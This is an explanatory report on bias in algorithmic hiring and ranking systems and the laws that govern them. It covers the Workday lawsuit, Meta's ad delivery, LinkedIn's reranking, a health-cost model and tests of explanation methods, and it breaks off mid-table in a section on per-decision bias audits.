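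Many employers can avoid the law by deciding that it does not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human decision. Outsiders cannot easily check how much weight a recruiter gives a score. An employer that has not posted an audit may be breaking the law or may have decided that its tool is not covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found employers' discretion over whether the law applied to them had limited its effect.

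The city has also done little to enforce the law. In a review published in December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer protection department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

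### The case against Workday

A lawsuit can force a vendor to disclose more than an audit does. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and that all of them rejected him, some within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

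The first dispute was whether Mobley could sue Workday, since it had neither employed him nor declined to employ him. As Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains, Mobley argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the judge let the disparate impact claim proceed but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action.

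*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* is also a dispute about what Workday's tools target. The court's order of May 2025 describes Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports how well they match, from "strong" to "low". This tool uses the text of the posting as a proxy for a good employee, so its results depend on how well the employer described the job. The plaintiffs allege that a second tool detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. If so, its target would be the employer's past behaviour, including any prejudice. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, much as pymetrics did, but Workday denies this.

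In June 2026 the judge let the plaintiffs add claims under California law. She held that the law could apply even to people seeking jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out people through "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday responded that its technology looks only at job qualifications, but a model can treat an unbroken employment record as a qualification and so mark down people who have been ill.

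The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the people in the collective. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday and others handed over do not include applicants' ages, which are needed to calculate an impact ratio for older applicants.

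Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because most applicants would face rejection with or without them. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. Comparing impact ratios between employers with the features and employers without them would be more informative.

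The judge has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### The legal limits in the United States and the European Union

Title VII and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 are still the main federal limits on hiring tools in the United States, although the Justice Department's 2026 opinion would make disparate-impact cases harder to win. Separate federal statutes protect people aged 40 or over and people with disabilities.

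Federal agencies have become less willing to bring or support such cases. The EEOC backed Mobley's lawsuit against Workday early on, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected few or no new disparate-impact cases from federal agencies, and more from states and private plaintiffs.

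States have meanwhile added their own rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and that it prohibits discriminatory uses. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

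In the European Union, equality law prohibits neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The AI Act of 2024 classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, check training data for bias and allow for human oversight. They will also have to record what the system is designed to optimise for and keep that record available to regulators, though not to applicants. The act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

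## Ranking systems in use: patients, job advertisements, candidate search and social feeds

A hiring tool often ends in a yes or a no, but a ranking also determines how much attention each person or item gets. Readers look hardest at the top of a list. The share of readers who examine the item in a given place is its exposure, which companies can measure with eye tracking or estimate by swapping results, as *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) explains. A common assumption is that exposure at rank j is

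vⱼ = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

This gives 1.00 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.43 in fourth and 0.29 in tenth.

Suppose the call centre ranks its ten applicants by predicted marks. The five from group A come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 6th and 8th, with an average exposure of 0.56. Group B's average exposure is 0.35, or 0.62 times group A's. Its average score is only 15% lower. If the managers have marked everyone in B down by 0.10, the correct order without that penalty alternates between the groups, and the exposure ratio should be 0.80. B's best applicant gets about a third less exposure by appearing fourth instead of second.

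The size of the effect depends on the attention curve. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) notes that other researchers model attention as declining geometrically. If half of the remaining readers stop after each place, B's exposure is 12% of A's.

Even perfect scores cannot make exposure match merit in a single list, because one of two equally good applicants has to come second. *Equity of Attention* (2018) proposes evening out exposure over a series of rankings. Two people who take turns in first and second place would each have an average exposure of 0.82. This suits a search engine that answers the same query many times, but not an employer who draws up one list for one post.

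### Patients: cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The health systems use commercial models to find these patients. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such model at a large academic hospital. They had the model's inputs, scores and target, as well as data on the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get all of these. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. A score in the top 3% automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

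The model used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. Race was not an input. The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score, first on health and then on cost.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
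| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check against its own target would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with measures of patients' health. Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

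Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

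No model could be expected to achieve this, because the swaps used patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted. The retraining experiments are a better guide. The researchers trained three models on the same inputs, each with a different target, and tested them on a held-out third of the data.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
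|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, without a penalty term or any use of race. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters because the programme was partly intended to save money.

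Doctors made little difference to the racial mix. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same fault. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, and Obermeyer and colleagues still hoped to include the change in a later version.

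Chronic conditions are also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses, so the new target may still understate the needs of people with poor access to care. The programme also assumes that the sickest patients will benefit most from it. Testing that would require comparing similar patients with and without the extra help.

### Job advertisements: the employer's choice and the platform's

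An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Facebook's owner, Meta, then decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. Each time a space comes up, the platform holds an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

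The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants. The advertisement with the highest total value wins the space, so the auction is a ranking in which only the top advertisement is shown.

Small differences in the prediction can therefore have large effects. Suppose an employer bids £2 for a click, and the model predicts that 1.2% of men and 1.0% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 2.4p when the user is a man and 2.0p when the user is a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 2.2p for everyone, every man sees the job advertisement and no woman does. In practice the value of the best rival varies, which makes the effect smaller.

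A skewed audience may have causes other than these predictions. The employer may have targeted men, more men may have been online, or other advertisers may have outbid the employer for women. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of the predictions from these other causes by running their own advertisements at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and changing only the content.

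The researchers had to keep the budget fixed because it also affects who sees an advertisement. When they ran an identical advertisement with different daily budgets, men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budget and under 45% at the highest. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach and that advertisers with small budgets therefore lose the auctions for them.

With the budget fixed, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job. Their lumber industry advertisements reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Facebook does not report users' race, so the researchers uploaded lists of White voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, then inferred the audience's race from location.

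Ali and colleagues tested whether these differences arose because men and women reacted differently once they saw the advertisements. They made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US adults, the audience for the invisible male pictures was still about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the female ones. Because users could not see the pictures, Facebook must have classified them automatically and predicted who would respond.

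To rule out qualifications as an explanation for who sees a job ad, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications but are done by different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% were men, and Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The researchers ran ads for each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn.

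On Facebook, women's share of the audience differed significantly between the two advertisements in all nine runs, and the Domino's job was shown to relatively more men than the Instacart job. On LinkedIn, the difference was significant in only one run, and barely so. However, the samples were small, and the platform hid the location of at least a third of viewers, which left the researchers unable to infer those viewers' gender. In one run, women made up 49% of identified viewers for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. The gap is in the direction one would expect from the two companies' workforces, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance.

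The first runs used a "conversion" goal, under which the platform looks for people who will act on the advertisement. The researchers repeated the Facebook tests with a "reach" goal, under which it shows the advertisement to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed but remained significant in at least two of three runs for every pair. Some of the skew may therefore come from the employer's goal, but the rest comes from the platform.

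Neither goal measures whether the viewers would be good at the job. Facebook can easily record a click within seconds, but the employer learns who can do the work months later and may never tell Facebook. The audits share part of this limitation, since they measured who saw the job ads but not who applied or was hired.

### A limit on the skew

In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case about housing advertisements by agreeing to limit skew in their delivery. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports that Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which began with housing in 2023 and later covered employment and credit.

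The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. For each group g, eᵍ is the group's share of all advertising views in the eligible audience over the past 30 days, and aᵍ is its share of this advertisement's views. The variance, as the settlement defines it, is

½ Σ |eᵍ − aᵍ|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views and the advertisement's views split 40 to 60, the variance is 10%. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers Meta's bids to bring the split of the advertisement's views closer to that of the eligible views. The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% for gender in 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and for race in 81% of them.

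These limits are less strict than they seem. A split of 40 to 60 is an impact ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The limit can allow much larger disparities for small groups. If Black users account for 12% of eligible views and 2% of an advertisement's views, the variance is again 10%, but they see the advertisement at about 15% of the rate of everyone else.

Imana and colleagues identify other gaps in the settlement's terms. These count views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal treatment. They also give every advertisement equal weight, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. Meta could in principle leave the largest housing campaigns uncorrected and still comply, though the researchers had no evidence that it did.

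To test the system, they ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and declared one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. None was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing advertisements and one of each pair had to go undeclared. They used 18 of the pairs to measure variance by race, which was above 10% in every pair without the system and below 10% with it. With the system on, advertisements also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.0%.

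A constraint can narrow a gap by making the better-served group worse off. In four of six tests, an advertisement for a hair product that would normally go mostly to Black women reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. For a job advertisement, that would mean fewer men and fewer women hearing about the job.

The system changed the audience much less when the researchers declared the hair-product advertisement as employment rather than housing. Black users made up 55 to 60% of the audience under the employment label, compared with 43 to 44% under the housing label and 60 to 65% with the system off. This result comes from one advertisement tested on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker limit where no settlement required one.

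Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget between groups instead of using Meta's system. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so balancing delivery did not have to reduce reach. *Into the Unknown* (2026) considers budget splits that advertisers could run themselves, for example after noticing that their advertisements seldom reach people over 65. But advertisers would need to know who belongs to which group, and Facebook has barred them from targeting job advertisements by age or gender since 2019.

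Two European rights bodies have found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had shown "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The campaign group Global Witness had tested Facebook's job advertisements in the Netherlands and five other countries. In October 2025 France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination and gave Meta three months to act (HRD, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). Meta rejected the French ruling in November (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

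### Candidate search: fixing the order after scoring

LinkedIn Recruiter is a search engine that employers use to find candidates. Its model ranks people by the predicted chance of a successful hire. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a program that LinkedIn added after this model to balance the results by gender.

For each search, the program calculates p, each gender's share of the candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. It then fills the list from the top. Among the first k places, each gender should have at least pk people, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to its highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender has not reached its maximum.

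Suppose the call centre applied this to groups A and B, which each have five of the ten applicants. A's best applicant, who scores 0.90, takes first place. The top two must include at least one person from each group, so B's best applicant, at 0.78, takes second place ahead of A's second best, at 0.85. The rest of the list alternates in the same way, which raises B's exposure from 62% to 80% of A's. B's exposure remains lower because an applicant from A comes first in every pair.

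This order is correct if the managers underrate B by 0.10, but the program would produce the same list if their marks were accurate.

LinkedIn tested the program for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom, chosen at random, saw the balanced lists.

| Measure | Original ranking | Balanced ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for each gender at every rank | 33% | 95% |
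| Average skew for the worse-represented gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | within 1% |
| Messages that received a positive reply | baseline | within 1% |

The skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a gender's share of the results and its target share. The averages correspond to about 77% of the target share before the change and 99% after it. LinkedIn then introduced the program for all Recruiter users.

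The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the program balanced the lists without reducing the number of messages or positive replies. Those two measures are weak indicators of candidate quality, though. A recruiter who plans to contact 20 people may contact 20 whichever list appears, and a positive reply shows interest rather than suitability. The published results do not cover who received the messages, who got the jobs or how well the people hired performed. If hiring managers' preferences match the original model's rankings, they may undo much of the change, as Parasurama and Ipeirotis found with equal shortlists.

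The target share depends on the recruiter's criteria. A search that requires ten years of unbroken employment will exclude many women who took time off to raise children, and the program will reproduce the gender balance of the remaining candidates.

The method can also fail to meet the minimums when there are four or more groups, because several groups can need the same place at once. Geyik and colleagues prove that it always meets them with up to three. They developed another version that looks ahead and always meets the minimums, but it lowers average scores. LinkedIn used the simpler version because it was balancing only gender.

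They chose to correct the order after scoring because the same program works with any model and can run after every other filter. But the program uses gender to order people, and it is unclear whether the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by sex covers a search engine run by another company.

### Social feeds: a sum of predicted reactions

A social media feed ranks posts for each reader. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, published the weights it used. A model predicted the probability of several reactions to a post, and the post's score was

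score = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of reaction i and wᵢ its weight. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. Asking to see fewer such posts, or muting or blocking the author, had a weight of −74, and reporting the post had −369.

Suppose a pleasant post gets likes from 10% of readers and replies from 1%, for a score of 0.185. A provocative post that gets likes from only 2% but replies from 4% scores 0.55, about three times as much. If 0.1% of readers also report the provocative post, its score falls to 0.181, just below that of the pleasant one.

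Reports are much rarer than likes, so a report needs a much larger weight to have any effect. The large weights therefore do not mean that Twitter cared 738 times as much about a report as about a like. According to Twitter's documentation, its engineers originally set the weights so that each reaction would contribute about equally on average, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

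Every term in this multi-attribute objective is a reaction that Twitter could record. No term measures whether readers were glad to have seen a post, so an angry reply counts the same as a grateful one.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. The researchers preregistered their analysis and asked users about the posts. Twitter's ranking showed users more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

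The researchers then explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have favoured posts that agreed with users' existing views. Stated preferences are therefore another incomplete target. A reader might sincerely prefer a feed with no opposing opinions, while the platform or the public might want readers to see some.

### Targets, weights and constraints compared

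| System | Original objective | Repair | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient ranking | Predicted medical costs | New target: health combined with cost | 84% less excess illness among Black patients with the same scores |
| Job advertisements | Bids and predicted responses | Constraint on the audience | Variance by race below 10% under the housing label, but not under the employment label |
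| Candidate search | Predicted chance of a hire | Constraint on gender at each rank | Balanced results in 95% of searches, up from 33% |
| Social feed | Weighted sum of predicted reactions | New target: stated preferences | Less hostile content, but possibly less variety of opinion |

None of these repairs relied on new weights alone. The patient model's combined target came closest, since someone had to decide how much weight to give health relative to cost. Twitter could have given replies less weight, but Milli and colleagues compared entire ranking methods, so their results do not show how much that would have helped.

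The hospital could change its target because it already had diagnoses and test results for the same patients, whereas Facebook had no record of who would do a job well. A constraint is easier to introduce because it doesn't require such a record, but someone still has to decide the right balance.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients whom the patient model automatically identified. White patients therefore appeared disadvantaged on selection rates alone, with an impact ratio of 0.63. Requiring equal selection rates would have removed Black patients from a programme in which they were already under-represented relative to their needs.

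## Tests of explanation methods: which wrong objectives they can reveal

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the patient-ranking model because they knew its target and had medical records to check it against. An applicant or recruiter who doubts a hiring score usually doesn't know the model's target or have records to check it against, and asks for an explanation of the score instead.

### Three ways to explain a score

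The most direct way is to use a model that people can read. In a linear model, each input has one weight, and the score is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, which anyone can plot to see how the score changes with that input:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

If a model is too complicated to read, a feature attribution can divide a single score among the inputs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for SHAP, a popular method based on game theory:

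φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes j, and v(S) is the expected score given only the inputs in S. In effect, SHAP reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the expected score.

A counterfactual is a change to the application that would alter the result.

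Suppose the call centre measures each input in standard deviations from the average applicant, and its model is

score = 0.5 × test + 0.3 × experience − 0.4 × career gap

One applicant has standardised values of +1 for the test, 0 for experience and +1.5 for career gap. These contribute +0.5, 0 and −0.6, for a score of −0.1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, SHAP gives the same three contributions. The applicant fails at a cut-off of 0.2, but would have passed with a career gap 0.75 standard deviations shorter, a test result 0.6 standard deviations higher or one standard deviation more experience.

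All three tools reveal the penalty for a career gap, but they would give the same results whether the model predicted how many callers' problems a person solves or what a manager thinks of them.

Attributions are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose the firm sets the weights on the test and the gap to zero, so the score is just 0.3 × experience, and that experience and gaps have a correlation of −0.5. Someone who knew only this applicant's gap would expect below-average experience and a score of −0.225. SHAP in the form above averages over the possible orders and assigns −0.11 to the gap and +0.11 to experience, although the model ignores the gap. Versions of SHAP that treat the inputs as independent assign zero to the gap.

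### Which faults each tool can reveal

| Tool | Poor target | Wrong weights | Missing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | A clue, if someone recognises a weight as wrong | Yes, if the score adds up separate predictions for each goal | No |
| Feature attribution | A clue, for one applicant at a time | Partly, because a contribution also depends on the applicant | No |
| Counterfactual | A clue, if changing something irrelevant alters the result | Partly, by showing how much of one input makes up for another | No |

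A clue about the target is evidence only if a firm can compare it with something. The call centre could train a second model on how often callers' problems stayed solved. If the weight on career gaps was −0.4 in the original model and −0.1 in the second, most of the original penalty would come from the managers' opinions. Under Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' condition, leaving career gaps out of the original model would then make it better at predicting solved problems.

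The weights on inputs also differ from the weights on goals. Twitter's formula added up separate predictions of likes, replies and reports, so readers could see how much each counted. If an engineer instead adds a penalty to the loss, the finished screener has no term for it. The penalty changes the weights on the test, experience and the gap, but nobody could work out its size from those three weights. The firm would learn more by measuring the difference between men's and women's scores.

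Explanations of a model cannot reveal that a goal is missing from its loss. A firm that cares how long people stay but forgot to include this in the loss would train the same model and get the same explanations as a firm that does not care. The first firm can discover its mistake only from outcome data, such as how long people with high scores stay.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a readable model revealing a poor target comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. But a less accurate system, which produced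 readable rules, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

The target was death after whatever treatment the patient received, but the hospitals needed to know the risk without that treatment. Guerdan and colleagues would class this as an intervention effect, like that of the mentors who made weak recruits look better. Accuracy tests could not reveal this mismatch because the test records came from patients treated in the same way.

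The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network for asthma, such as removing that input. They rejected the network anyway because it might contain similar patterns that nobody would find, for example one involving pregnant women, who might also have received aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had the same fault but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

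Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had curves for single inputs and terms for ten pairs of inputs. It again treated asthma as protective. It also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too had received earlier or more intensive care. The model was readable and had a higher AUC than random forests, a standard method that is hard to read (0.858 compared with 0.846).

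The asthma term can be repaired in more than one way. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates an editing tool that sets it to zero, giving patients with asthma an average risk. The edit is cautious, since their real risk may be above average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding a missing input closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model would probably reverse the term's sign. Lipton makes the same point about linear models, where vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether age is an input.

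Removing the asthma term would normally make the model look slightly less accurate on the old records, because asthma did predict survival there. The case for removing it rests on doctors' knowledge that asthma is dangerous, which made the rule look wrong to them. By contrast, a penalty for career gaps might look sensible to a manager who shares the prejudice behind it. Readers can recognise a poor target from an explanation only if they know something that the target's records do not contain.

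### Planting a fault and looking for it

The asthma case cannot show how often explanations fail, because nobody counts the patterns that readers miss. Researchers can measure the failure rate by planting a fault themselves.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, models estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They called a model faulty if adding the tag to other images made it choose "before puberty" more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

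They then produced heat maps, which are feature attributions for pixels, and compared them using a similarity score. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means two maps look slightly alike, and a score above 0.75 means they look very alike.

| Maps compared | Three common methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
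| Sound model on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

Someone who already suspects the tag will usually see it highlighted in tagged images. But the maps also partly highlight the tag for sound models, which ignore it, so the check can raise a false alarm. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even when the user knew what to look for.

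A user who doesn't know about the tag would probably examine ordinary images, as in the last row. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a user. Their scores support this less clearly, because three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar, so the fault may have changed them. However, two sound models might also produce different maps, and an employer normally has only one model to examine.

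Another method, TCAV, measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names, so it cannot find a signal that nobody thinks to name. It found the tag and a pattern of stripes, with fewer false alarms, but missed the blur. In an experiment with 200 people, participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject faulty models with any of the methods.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a second program to distinguish faulty from sound models using explanations of 70 of each, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

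| Explanation given to the program | Correct, flat shapes | Correct, three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Most influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts extracted from the model | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The program was right at least 98% of the time on heat maps of the three-dimensional shapes, even when the picture lacked the signal and belonged to a class the fault did not affect. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person to the fault.

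This counters the claim that the information isn't there, but it would not help an employer much. The program learned from 70 models labelled as having the fault it was meant to detect, and a firm with one screener and an unknown fault has no such examples.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Newer methods search for the fault automatically. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to read training texts and suggest superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. Their program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the program checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

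The test of UNMASK used two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had established some of the shortcuts that such models use, such as treating "not" or "never" as a sign of contradiction. UNMASK found ten patterns in the data, including these shortcuts. The editing test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high in examples with one of the patterns, but that pattern had no reliable effect on either model. Someone looking only at correlations in the data would have wrongly concluded that both models relied on it.

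These counts show how many of the patterns the models used, but they don't cover shortcuts that the search missed. A second test gives some idea of those. It used online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which human annotators had marked mentions of eight identity groups. Without seeing those marks, UNMASK recovered six of the eight groups. It missed "male" and "female", which would be a serious gap in a hiring audit.

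UNMASK can find only patterns that can be stated as true-or-false rules, which excludes topic and writing style. Its edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect may exaggerate the importance of each.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a control test on film reviews, where words like "wonderful" predict a positive label because the label measures whether the review is positive. UNMASK tested 13 patterns and correctly reported that the model exploited none. In hiring, a search that assumes the labels are correct could miss a poor target. If managers reward people who stay late, phrases about long hours predict good marks because staying late is part of what the marks measure, so the search might accept those phrases as legitimate.

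The planted tags have a similar limitation. They are unrelated to the real task, so a model that relies on them fails once they are gone. By contrast, a model trained on managers' marks keeps predicting those marks on new records, so testing it there does not reveal that the target is wrong. Only a few tests plant a fault in the target itself. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) trained a detector of buses and trains on pictures of cars, vans and lorries mislabelled as buses and trains, and found that heat maps did not significantly help people choose the better model.

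Isley and colleagues also planted a fault in the target, by altering admissions scores, and used a counterfactual test, a gender-swapping audit. The audit detected large biases but could have missed a small one. The text model already slightly favoured women, and their formula implies that a planted gap of about two-thirds of a point in men's favour would have cancelled this out, so the audit would have found no bias.

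### An audit of one decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies counterfactuals to the legal measure of adverse impact. For each applicant x, the audit creates a copy x′ with the same qualifications but with sex, race and age group set to those of a favoured group. It then scores both:

Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

If only one of the two scores reaches the cut-off, the audit flags the decision as one that the protected traits changed.

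Barach did not have access to vendors' software, so he trained simple models on public data and audited those. In the main test, "passing" means the model predicts an income above $50,000 from US census records. The second test uses criminal-justice records, and passing means a low-risk assessment. Barach then reversed every flagged decision.

| Records and disadvantaged group | Impact ratio before | Impact ratio after |
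|---|---|---|
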